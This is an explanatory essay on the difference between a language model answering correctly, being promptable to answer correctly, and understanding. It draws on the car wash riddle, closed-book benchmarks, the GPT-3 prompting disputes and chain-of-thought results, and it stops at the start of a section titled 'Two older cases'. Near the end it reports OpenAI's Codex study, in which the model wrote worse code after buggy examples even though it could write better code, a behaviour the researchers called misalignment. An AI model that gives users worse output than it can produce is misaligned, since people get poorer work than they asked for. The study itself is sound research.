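# Understanding, answering correctly, and being promptable to answer correctly: three claims about what language models know

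## The three claims, and how a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, and people use it to answer questions about almost anything. Researchers judge such models mostly by asking them questions and counting the right answers. That count can easily lead people to say that a model knows some medicine, that it could answer the medical questions if somebody asked in the right way, or that it understands medicine. These are different claims that need different tests, but people often offer evidence for one as evidence for another.

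In a riddle that spread on social media in February 2026, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and must decide whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. A test of one model on this riddle could go three ways. The model may answer "drive" right away. It may answer "walk", and change to "drive" only after the tester puts a few similar questions with worked answers before the riddle. Or it may answer "drive" right away, but also answer "drive" when the errand is changed to buying a gift card at the car wash, which doesn't require the car.

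Real models have come close to all of these. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, recount that the four chat assistants in the original post all recommended walking, and that only five of 53 models in a later test got the question right across repeated trials. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put it to a single model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, twenty times in each of several ways, with the distance raised to 100 metres. To the plain question the model never once replied "drive". Telling it to act as an expert adviser changed nothing. When Jo also told it to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order, it replied "drive" 17 times out of 20. (This was an instruction and not a set of worked examples, but the pattern is the same.)

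The gift card is Li and colleagues' own variation. They then built 100 pairs of everyday questions in which one small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, removes a hidden obstacle and reverses the sensible choice. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on the versions with the obstacle. In 18% of trials without the obstacle, it still chose as if the obstacle were there, compared with about 10% for human raters.

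### What each claim says

A prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers, including the question and any instructions or examples. The default prompt is the question alone, in the format people normally use with the model. The same question can be put into many different prompts. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) describe a prompting strategy as a function that turns a question into an input. For example, one strategy might turn the pair of numbers 23 and 34 into "What is 23 + 34?", while another might turn it into "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model may do better with one than with the other.

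A model *answers correctly* if it gives right answers to a stated set of questions under a stated prompt and a stated sampling setting, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words. The claim has no definite meaning unless all three are stated. The prompt means the whole prompt, including any text around the instructions. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in 100 out of 100 runs when given four-step reasoning instructions on their own. When the same instructions were placed inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, it answered correctly in 0 out of 20 runs with one and 6 out of 20 with the other.

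A model is *promptable* if it gives right answers under at least one prompt from a stated set of allowed prompts. With Q for the set of questions and P for the set of allowed prompts:

M is promptable on Q if and only if there is some p in P such that M answers Q correctly under p.

Whether a model counts as promptable depends on which prompts P includes. Harding and Sharadin imagine telling a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asking it for 23 + 34. The reply is right, but it is no evidence that the model can add. If P includes prompts that give the answers away, every model that follows instructions is promptable on any set of questions. The position of "there is" in the definition also matters, because it requires one prompt that works across the whole set. If the tester could pick a new prompt for each question, "say yes" and "say no" would be enough to get any model through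 any yes-or-no exam, because the tester would be supplying the answers.

To *understand* a topic is to grasp it well enough to explain it, apply it and handle changed cases. No single list of questions covers all of that, and people disagree about what the grasp consists in. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues that draws on philosophy and cognitive science, recommends putting every claim about understanding in the form "Does S understand T?" and specifying S and T exactly. S might be the trained model alone, the model with internet access, or the model together with the person who writes its prompts. So if a right answer depends on skilful prompting, one can fairly ask whether the credit belongs to the model or to the pair. Test scores often don't show whether understanding consists in good performance or good performance is only a sign of it, and the review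 uses an imaginary look-up table and an imaginary equation to explain the difference.

### Which claims follow from which

A model that answers a set of questions correctly under the default prompt is promptable on that set, as long as the default prompt is among the allowed ones. But a promptable model may still fail under the default prompt, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it scored 0 out of 20 with the default prompt and 17 with another. One successful prompt is enough to prove that a model is promptable. Proving that it isn't requires trying every allowed prompt, which is feasible only when there are few of them, so "not promptable" usually means that nobody has found a working prompt yet.

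Neither claim implies understanding. Li and colleagues tested seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), and only GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash in all six phrasings of the question. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly each model leaned towards walking, both to the car wash and to a coffee shop, where no car is needed. If the need for the car decided the answer, distance should make no difference on the trip to the car wash. It made a difference in all seven models, and the curves for the two trips had much the same shape. GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly because it leaned only slightly towards walking on either trip, even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away. The need for the car did have some effect, since it shifted every model towards driving by a roughly constant amount. But the score on the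 original riddle would suggest that only GPT-OSS-120B understood that the car has to be at the car wash, and the distance curves don't support that.

Conversely, understanding a topic should lead to right answers across many tasks, but it doesn't guarantee any particular one. An accountant who understands tax law may not remember this year's threshold, or may copy a figure wrongly. A model can also fail because of an unlucky draw in sampling, an unfamiliar answer format, or a long prompt that distracts it from the question. It is less clear whether understanding implies being promptable to answer correctly. In ordinary usage, it would be strange to say that someone understands a subject if no reasonable question could ever bring that understanding out. But someone who defines understanding by a model's internal states can allow for such a case.

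In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of the language in concrete situations. People make false starts and change plan mid-sentence even when they know the grammar. A phrase such as "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out" obeys the rules of English, but listeners lose track of it because their memory is limited. Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), with examples of failure both with and without the underlying knowledge. Babies drop their toys as if gravity did not exist, but they stare longer at objects that float than at objects that rest on something, so they do expect unsupported objects to fall. English speakers who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin, however, lack the knowledge itself.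 For a language model, competence is an underlying capacity and performance is what the model shows of it on a given occasion. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that passing one test does not establish a capacity and failing one does not rule it out. This distinction can be misused to excuse any wrong answer as a mere lapse of performance, unless whoever makes the excuse says beforehand what would count against it.

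### From prompt to answer

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. Software around the model then picks a token, usually at random in line with the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the answer is complete. The picking is called sampling. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest scores, and as T approaches zero the top token wins every time.

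Li and colleagues read the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" from their seven open-weight models. In the six that favoured walking, the average lead of "walk" over "drive" ranged from 2.2 to 13.8 on a logarithmic scale. A lead of 2.2 means odds of nine to one. If those two words were the only candidates, a model with that lead would still reply "drive" one time in ten at a temperature of 1, about one time in 24 at the 0.7 that Jo used, and never at zero. A lead of 13.8 means odds of nearly a million to one, so sampling would almost never produce "drive". Testers therefore learn little from a single reply about how likely a right answer is. To find out, they have to repeat the question or look at the probabilities.

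Training on raw text produces a base model, which continues documents and may well follow a question with another question. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen material to change its weights (the numbers that make up the model). This produces a chat model, which responds to text as a request. On *FewMMBench* (2026), a set of tasks for models that handle images as well as text, adding worked examples to the prompt produced large gains for base models, some in double digits, but almost none for models with instruction training.

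These worked examples are called few-shot examples, and a prompt without any is a zero-shot prompt. The examples don't change the model's weights. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write intermediate steps before its answer. This can help because each new token depends on the text before it, including text the model has just written. Jo's trials show this on a small scale. In all 17 successes, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it had described the task as getting the person there.

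Neither technique reliably improves performance. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that worked solutions to mathematics problems helped older or weaker models such as LLaMA2-7B, but mostly improved only the format of the answer for stronger ones such as the larger Qwen2.5 models. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports sizable drops in performance when long worked solutions were added to the prompts of models already trained to reason at length. When Li and colleagues told four models to think step by step, the models' ability to tell the paired questions apart hardly changed.

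Elicitation is the general term for changing the prompt, the sampling or, slightly, the weights to bring out what a model can already do. The changes to the weights must be small because enough fine-tuning would teach the model something new.

Researchers can also look inside the model. The text passes through a stack of layers before the model produces its final scores. At each layer, every token has an internal state, which is a list of numbers (2,560 of them in a fairly small model). A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from these states. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) used probes to find out what few-shot examples do. The researchers laid out the names of fruits on a grid and gave the model a list of the fruits along a path that wandered across the grid one step at a time.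 The model had to work out the layout and name the fruit two places to the right of a given one. It did better when the researchers added solved examples, each with the fruits in new places. But a probe trained to read which fruits were neighbours worked equally well with and without the examples.

So the layout could be read from the model's internal states even without examples in the prompt, but the model used it more when it had examples. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a powerful probe may learn the task by itself, and that a model may not use the information a probe can read. Matsutani and colleagues tested the second concern by erasing the part of the internal states that carried the layout. Compared with erasing a random part, this damaged the answers more when the prompt contained examples.

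### One score, three models

Suppose three models take the same 100-question exam and each gets 70 right under the default prompt. The testers then reword the questions without changing their meaning. Next, they look for the best allowed prompt. Finally, they keep that prompt and alter a detail in every question so that the right answer changes. Rewording questions and altering details are both perturbation tests, which check whether a model's answer changes when it should and otherwise stays the same. The numbers in the table are invented.

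| Model | Default prompt | Reworded questions, default prompt | Best allowed prompt | Changed cases, best allowed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 69 | 72 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 54 | 94 | 90 |
| C | 70 | 68 | 73 | 31 |

Model A is steady, and its score of 70 is a fair picture of what it can do. Model B's score depends heavily on wording, but with the right prompt it beats the others by a wide margin, including on changed cases. Model C handles rewording, so it has done more than memorize the exact sentences. But its score drops sharply when the right answer changes, as it would if the model had learned a shortcut such as always choosing the cautious option.

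Which of the three models knows the most depends on what knowing is, and there are four main views. On the first, a model knows what it answers correctly, so the three are level on the original exam. On the second, a model knows what a suitable prompt can bring out, so B is well ahead. On the third, a model knows what its internal states encode, so ranking the three would require probing them, because the table has no data from inside the models. On the fourth, understanding requires connected knowledge that can be put to new uses, so the 31 in the last column matters more than any of the 70s.

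## The view that a model knows what it answers correctly

On the simplest of the four views, a model knows what it answers correctly, and there is nothing further to find out. Schools treat pupils roughly this way in exams. The view also suits people who use chat assistants, since they see the replies and never the weights. Claims about what a model answers correctly are much easier to check than claims about its inner workings, because anyone can read the questions and check the marking, and a second tester can give the same model the same questions and compare results.

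### Filling in the blank

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) defined a model as knowing a fact if it could fill in the blank in a sentence stating that fact. They represented each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). For each relation they wrote one sentence template by hand, which turned this example into "Dante was born in ___". Without extra training for the task, each model ranked about 21,000 candidate words for the blank, and its answer counted as correct only if the right word came first.

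BERT-large, the strongest of the six models, averaged 32.3% over 41 relations covering about 34,000 facts. It scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as "capital of", and 24.3% on relations where a subject can have several objects. A program that ignored the subject and always gave the most common object for the relation would score 22.0%. Much of BERT-large's score could therefore come from knowing which answers are common.

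The marking also lowered BERT-large's score. When the missing word was Gordon Scholes's political party, the model ranked "Labour" first and the listed answer, "Labor", fifth, so it got no credit. Across all the relations, the right word was among its top ten in about 60% of cases.

Petroni and colleagues called their scores a lower bound on what the models knew, because a different template worked better for some relations. They also warned that BERT-large might have learned which names tend to occur together without "understanding" the sentences that connect them. This warning is irrelevant on a strict version of the view, because a model that fills in the blank with "Florence" knows that Dante was born there, however it learned to give that answer.

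### Closed-book tests of current models

Current chat models can write out answers, so testers ask them questions. In a closed-book test, the model has no search tools or documents to consult. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test, with questions hard enough to challenge the leading models. Artificial Analysis, the testing firm that runs it, now uses a version with 3,000 questions. Each model gets every question once, with plain instructions and no worked examples (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the results page, at 79% (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*).

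These scores change little when the questions change. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the published questions with their scores on the questions it keeps private. The two sets had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

But a fixed list of questions stops distinguishing strong models once they all get most of the questions right. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, looked at 52 tests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used for their models. At least one company's models had reached 80% on 27 of them, including nearly all the tests from before 2025. To tell strong models apart again, testers replace the easy questions. Artificial Analysis did this for version 1.1, and most models' scores fell although the models had not changed.

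### Understanding as satisfactory answers

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, extend the view from single facts to whole subjects. They draw on pragmatism, the philosophical tradition in which the meaning of a concept lies in its practical consequences. They accept that an agent understands a subject if all its behaviour fits that claim, and they think examining the agent's internals would add nothing. They reject the idea that a person can understand a subject and still be unable to answer questions about it, arguing that someone who can't solve any addition problem doesn't understand arithmetic.

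Their definition starts with a scope, which is a set of questions with a probability attached to each, so that common or important questions can count for more. A scoring function S gives every answer a score from 0 to 1, and an answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". A system understands the scope if and only if it meets two conditions for a random question q from the scope:

average of S(q, answer to q) ≥ PG

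probability that S(q, answer to q) = 0 ≤ RID

PG is the passing grade, such as 0.7. RID is the highest acceptable rate of ridiculous answers, and it is very small. Requiring a 95% chance of answering 100 questions without a ridiculous answer, for example, sets RID at about 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

An ordinary wrong answer can still earn part of a point and only lowers the average. The score for "I don't know" depends on the question. It may be 0 for 1 + 1 and high for a question that nobody can yet answer. The limit on ridiculous answers matters because a language model can be excellent most of the time and occasionally absurd. A system that gives 95 perfect answers and five absurd ones averages 0.95 but still fails because of the absurd ones.

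No tester can ask every question in a large scope, so the test has to use a random sample. Suppose a model gives no ridiculous answer to n random questions. If its true rate of ridiculous answers is r, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model answers 300 questions without giving a ridiculous answer, we can be 95% confident that its rate of ridiculous answers is at most about 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would get through 300 questions without one only about 5% of the time. For n questions with no ridiculous answers, the bound is approximately 3 divided by n. It is 0.3% after 1,000 questions, and getting it below one in 2,000 takes about 6,000. With three ridiculous answers in 1,000, the bound rises to 0.94%, hardly better than after 300 questions with none.

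Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest using about 1,000 questions to estimate the average score and 10,000 to estimate the rate of ridiculous answers. If it costs $10 to have a person mark each answer, the larger test costs $100,000. These sample sizes are valid only if the questions are drawn at random from the scope, so the estimates aren't guaranteed to hold for 300 questions that an examiner picked by hand, or for users who ask different things.

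One proposal is to use a model's explanations to reduce the number of questions a tester must ask. If the model gives the exact procedure it uses for multiplication, the tester can check that procedure and use the remaining questions for other topics. This works only if the model always uses the procedure it gives.

Their verdict in 2024 was that language models could pass in very narrow scopes, such as naming capital cities, and failed in larger ones. The average score is no longer such an obstacle. Claude Fable 5.2's 79% on AA-Omniscience would clear a passing grade of 0.7 even if every other response earned nothing. The limit on ridiculous answers is harder to meet. From the published scores one can work out that the model gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions. AA-Omniscience does not separate ridiculous answers from merely wrong ones, but if even one in 200 of those wrong answers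 were ridiculous, the model would be over the limit. (These are deliberately hard questions, and it might do better on a scope closer to everyday use.)

### Guessing and admitting ignorance

A score that counts only right answers rewards guessing. If a guess has probability p of being right, it earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that this kind of marking gives models, and the labs that train them, a reason to attempt every question. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random will score 70% on average.

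AA-Omniscience adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more likely right than wrong.

Artificial Analysis also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate:

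hallucination rate = incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, so it can be far higher than the share of all its answers that are wrong.

The table gives late-2026 results on version 1.1, from the results page and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The figures for wrong answers and those marked "about" are calculated from the published figures.

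| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers, out of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |

Opus 5.5 is far more accurate than Argon, but their net scores are almost the same because Opus 5.5 gave about eight times as many wrong answers. Someone might prefer Opus 5.5 if they check every answer, but Argon if they act on the answers without checking. The hallucination rate can also mislead. Fable 5.2 has a higher rate than Opus 5.5 but gave fewer wrong answers, because it answered more questions correctly and so had fewer left to get wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also combines wide knowledge with frequent guessing. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model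 in the Intelligence Index* (2026), it is second only to Fable 5.2 in accuracy and has a hallucination rate of 59%. A low rate doesn't show wide knowledge either, since a model could reach 0% by declining every question.

Other publishers use the term "hallucination rate" for other quantities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a rate of 4.2%, which changed to 2% later the same afternoon. Artificial Analysis put the same model's rate at 50%. Figures so far apart can't be measurements of the same thing, and comparing them requires checking the numerator and denominator of each.

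Penalties for wrong answers also make it harder to tell how much a model knows, because a cautious model may decline questions it would have got right. Carbon's share of right answers was ten points higher than Argon's, and its share of wrong answers was about three points higher. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of the gain in right answers came from new knowledge and how much from a greater willingness to answer.

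### When the wording changes

All of these scores come from asking each question in one way. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested whether models give the same answer when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. Their test, ParaRel, has 328 fill-in-the-blank paraphrases for 38 relations, an average of between eight and nine per relation. Every model they tested had poor consistency, though it varied widely between relations.

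As *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) explains, ParaRel measures consistency only on relations with a single right answer, and the models must choose from a fixed list of candidates, so two correct answers, or two spellings such as "Labour" and "Labor", can't be mistaken for a disagreement. Finding true paraphrases is harder. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022), which extends the method to other languages, pairs "X was born in Y" with "X is originally from Y", but someone born in Y while their parents were on holiday there would not be originally from Y.

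One measure of consistency is the share of pairs of wordings that produce the same answer. Suppose a model gets the Dante question in eight wordings and answers Florence six times and Rome twice. Of the 28 pairs of wordings, 15 agree on Florence and one agrees on Rome, so consistency is 16 out of 28, or 57%, while accuracy is 75%. A model that answered Rome every time would have perfect consistency and no right answers, so testers need both numbers.

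The models in ParaRel were small by today's standards, and there is evidence that consistency improves with training. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) compares versions of RoBERTa trained on one million to about 30 billion tokens. Both accuracy and consistency across paraphrases rose with each increase in training text.

Current models still have this problem, at least when the text around the question changes. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has failed the car wash riddle when it was placed inside longer prompts. But this is only one riddle, and a longer prompt is a larger change than a paraphrase, so the example doesn't show how often rewording alone changes a current model's answers.

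A program that marks a test by searching replies for a fixed pattern may miss a right answer in an unexpected form. Artificial Analysis uses flexible answer checking to avoid such errors. But flexible checking doesn't help if a model is asked where Dante was born and answers "Florence" to one wording of the question and "Rome" to another. The view then implies that the model both knows and doesn't know where Dante was born, unless knowing a fact depends on how the question is worded, which isn't how people ordinarily talk about knowledge.

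### Scoring over many prompts

Defenders of the view can reply that a single wording is not a fair sample of the questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition includes the natural rephrasings of every question in the scope, so a model that fails on a rephrasing has got one of the questions wrong. In practice, a tester would choose a set of prompts in advance, run the test under each and report the average and spread of the scores.

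In the invented exam with three models, Models A and B scored the same on the original questions, but rewording the questions lowered A's score by one point and B's by 16. Across both wordings, A averaged 69.5 and B 62. A user who doesn't know which wording works best should expect better answers from A.

A model can be inconsistent even when its score has no spread across wordings. Suppose two models take the same test in four wordings and score 75% each time. The first gets the same three-quarters of the facts right in every wording. The second misses a different quarter of the facts in each wording, so it gets every fact wrong once. To tell them apart, the tester has to track each fact across the wordings and report the share that the model gets right in all of them, which is 75% for the first model and 0% for the second.

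How to summarize results across wordings depends on what the score is for. An average over typical wordings estimates how often users will get correct answers, while the share of facts the model gets right under every wording suits uses where a single error is serious. A tester could also credit the model with its best result. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) describes something close to this on the original fill-in-the-blank test, where researchers used a diverse set of prompts and significantly raised the scores of BERT models, as one would expect if the first scores were lower bounds. But a user who asks the plain question may still get a wrong answer, so crediting the best result means giving up the idea that a model knows only what it answers correctly by default.

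## The view that a model knows what a suitable prompt can bring out

A different view is that a model should be credited with its best result, so it knows whatever a suitable prompt can get it to answer correctly. A wrong answer to the plain question may then mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that the tester hasn't found the right prompt. Teachers often reason this way about pupils. If a nervous pupil can't answer a question but answers well once the teacher rephrases it, the teacher concludes that the pupil knew all along.

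### Why failures prove less than successes

The view spread among people who tried GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI opened to a limited group of testers in mid-2020. That July, a participant in the online discussion *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020) passed on a reminder to other users from the writer Gwern Branwen, who had tried the model: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence."

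The argument for this view is that it is hard to be right by accident. There are endless wrong replies to "What is 23 + 34?" and only one right number, so a model that keeps answering such questions correctly probably isn't guessing. But a model that can add may still answer wrongly because of a badly written prompt, a lack of examples or bad luck in sampling. Gwern compared this to an IQ test, on which a child can hardly score high by accident but can easily score low by not cooperating. Sabeti (2020), in *GPT-3*, a blog post about writing fiction with the model, likewise concluded that a failure shows only that the particular prompt didn't work.

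In 2021, OpenAI tested Codex, its model for writing computer code. The largest version solved 28.8% of a set of short programming problems with one attempt at each, and 72.3% with 100. A tester who stopped after one attempt would have missed 60% of the problems that the model could solve.

With enough attempts, though, even a rare success becomes likely. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

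1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. That is useful in programming, where automatic tests can pick out the program that works. But someone who asks for the date of an event and gets 100 different replies has no such way to find the right one.

### The disputes over GPT-3

Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, gave GPT-3 short stories to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a cold accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it, smells nothing and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." They took this as evidence that the model barely understood what its words meant.

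Marcus and Davis also reported a prompt that GPT-3 answered correctly. It put the same story after an introduction about dangerous and harmless mixtures, then asked for a choice between "a dangerous mixture" and "a safe mixture". GPT-3 chose the safe one. An optimist would infer that the model had the knowledge and the first prompt had failed to bring it out. Marcus and Davis replied that nobody can tell in advance which wording will produce the right answer, and that GPT-3 had learned how words relate to one another without learning about the world.

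Neither result is strong evidence. A character in a story who can't smell a drink and swallows it anyway may well be about to die, so the continuation could be reasonable fiction. And random guessing would pick the safe mixture half the time. The wider set of tests doesn't settle the matter either. Marcus and Davis ran 157 prompts and counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but they had first tried their ideas on AI Dungeon, a game built on GPT-3, and dropped the ones it handled well. They called the totals essentially meaningless for this reason.

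A second dispute produced better numbers. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Lacker (2020) used OpenAI's standard question-and-answer prompt, which contained five sensible questions with answers. When he asked how many eyes a blade of grass has, GPT-3 replied that it has one. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI responded that the prompt has to establish what the AI in the conversation can do. He added to the prompt two examples of nonsense and an introduction describing a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense.

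Sabeti (2020), in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, tested a longer version of this prompt. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Five of its seven mistakes on sensible questions were about things it could not have known, such as the password to a particular person's email account. But some errors came from the prompt. GPT-3 at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", apparently because both examples beginning with "How" were nonsense. It accepted the question after Sabeti added two sensible examples beginning with "How". It also rejected "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", and one of the nonsense examples had mentioned Hawaii and rainbows.

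Perhaps, then, GPT-3 was separating familiar questions from unusual ones. Davis (2022) tested this with questions that were odd but meaningful, and allowed "I don't know" as a third reply. GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis judged its performance better than chance but unreliable, and noted that his sample was very small.

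A commenter on *contra hofstadter on gpt 3 nonsense*, a 2022 post about the same dispute, pointed out that a warning that some questions are nonsense makes those questions much easier to spot. To be 80% sure that a question is nonsense, someone needs evidence that multiplies the odds by 8 if one question in three is nonsense, but by about 40,000 if only one in 10,000 is. So success with the special prompt shows a weaker ability than success without it. Another commenter reported that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released late that year, handled a well-known set of nonsense questions without the special prompt. But ChatGPT was a different model with further training, so this doesn't prove that GPT-3 had the stronger ability.

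### Doubts about the inference

The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, agreed that prompting can badly underestimate a model. GPT-3 had learned to continue text by people with every level of knowledge, and sometimes the best prediction is that the writer will make a mistake. A hungry mouse in a maze has a reason to use whatever abilities help it reach the food, but a prompt gives a model no comparable reason to answer well. He preferred tests that train the model, or a small component attached to it, on the task.

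He disagreed with GPT-3's enthusiasts about what a successful prompt proves. A person who searches for a good prompt uses their own knowledge of the language and the task, so the result measures the person and the model together. Comparisons between models are also hard to interpret, because a larger model that does better with the same prompt may be better at the task or only better at identifying the task from the prompt.

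He used translation from French as an example. Without worked examples, GPT-3 sometimes produced a blank line or repeated the French instead of translating it. Averaging good translations with these non-attempts gives the same score as uniformly mediocre translation. GPT-3 can't have learned French from a few dozen sentence pairs, so he concluded that it could already translate and that the examples mostly made it clear that somebody wanted a translation.

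He also asked what it means to get half the questions on a maths test wrong. A human student with that score has probably learned half the techniques, or become tired. A language model might fail on half the questions at random, or fail when a question is worded "solve for X" instead of "find X". It might also repeat a mistake because a consistent student would. nostalgebraist had read tens of thousands of samples and saw no stable set of skills behind the successes. If he was right, finding a prompt that works for one question is little evidence that the model can answer the next.

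Part of his argument soon needed correcting. He had noted that GPT-3, given worked examples, did about as well on most tasks as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller, and had written that nobody knew how much more GPT-3 could do. In November 2021 he added that P-tuning, a method that finds the prompt by training, had made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size. P-tuning also weakens the worry about the human helper, because no person has to write the prompt.

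### Thinking step by step

The clearest early success for the view came from getting models to write out their reasoning. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) presented prompts that made a model break a problem into parts before giving an answer. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed that such a prompt could be as simple as "Let's think step by step", added after each question. Once the model had written its reasoning, they fed the question and the reasoning back to it with a short phrase asking for the final answer.

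Adding "Let's think step by step" after each question raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 trained by OpenAI to follow instructions from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set. The phrase was the same for every question and contained no information about any answer, so these gains are much better evidence of what the model knew than a correct answer that someone got by adjusting the prompt for a single question.

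The choice of prompt can also change conclusions about whole families of models. Suzgun and colleagues (2022) tested this on hard tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. One task, Web of Lies, gives a chain of statements about who lies and asks whether a particular person is telling the truth. When the examples in the prompt gave only answers, Google's PaLM models of every size scored about 50%, the level of chance. When the examples also included reasoning, scores rose with model size from about 45% to about 100%. A researcher who used only the prompt without reasoning would have concluded that making the models larger didn't help.

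Current models need the phrase less, because developers now train many of them to write out their reasoning without being asked. The phrase did little for recent models on the paired everyday questions. More specific instructions can still matter, as they did for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the car wash riddle.

### The Codex definition of capability

OpenAI's researchers made the view more exact in 2021, when they introduced Codex. They counted a model as capable of a task if it had the capacity to perform it, even if that capacity was latent, meaning that it didn't show in ordinary use. A model qualifies if testers can make it perform the task by changing the prompt, by fine-tuning it on far less data than its original training used, or by altering its internals. Other techniques count too if they draw on abilities the model already has rather than add new ones. A model also qualifies if it can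 do another task that requires the first. For example, if adding three-digit numbers requires adding single digits, a model that can add three-digit numbers is also capable of adding single digits.

A test score alone can't show whether fine-tuning added an ability or uncovered one. The tester also needs some idea of what the model could do beforehand, which is what the test was supposed to find out. A small amount of training makes it more likely that the ability was already there, but no particular amount guarantees it. Inferring an ability from success on a larger task also takes more than a score, because the tester has to know that the model couldn't have done the larger task another way. It might, for instance, have memorized many of the three-digit sums.

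The researchers used the definition to study misalignment. They called a model misaligned if it gave a worse output than the user wanted, even though it could give a better one and could tell which output the user wanted. They suspected that Codex would continue bad code with more bad code, because it had learned to continue text the way similar text usually continues.

To test this, they chose 30 programming problems and wrote a subtly buggy solution to each. They then gave Codex 158 problems. Before each one they placed three solved examples with correct code, three with buggy code, or no examples. The problem itself never appeared among the examples. In some prompts they also added an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

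Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was larger for larger models. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Codex also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones. The researchers concluded that the model could write better code than it was writing. They also assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach it to recognize the instruction, which their definition counts as being able to tell what the user wanted. They therefore called the model misaligned.

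The researchers acknowledged a rival explanation, that buggy examples might be so unlike the training data that Codex can't write good code after seeing them. Codex would then lack robustness, even though it can write good code after good examples. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because Codex had trained on public code that contains plenty of mistakes, and they had chosen common kinds of bug, such as off-by-one errors. Their argument is reasonable, but they didn't test it directly. Success under one prompt doesn't by itself prove that the model could have succeeded under another.

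### Two older cases

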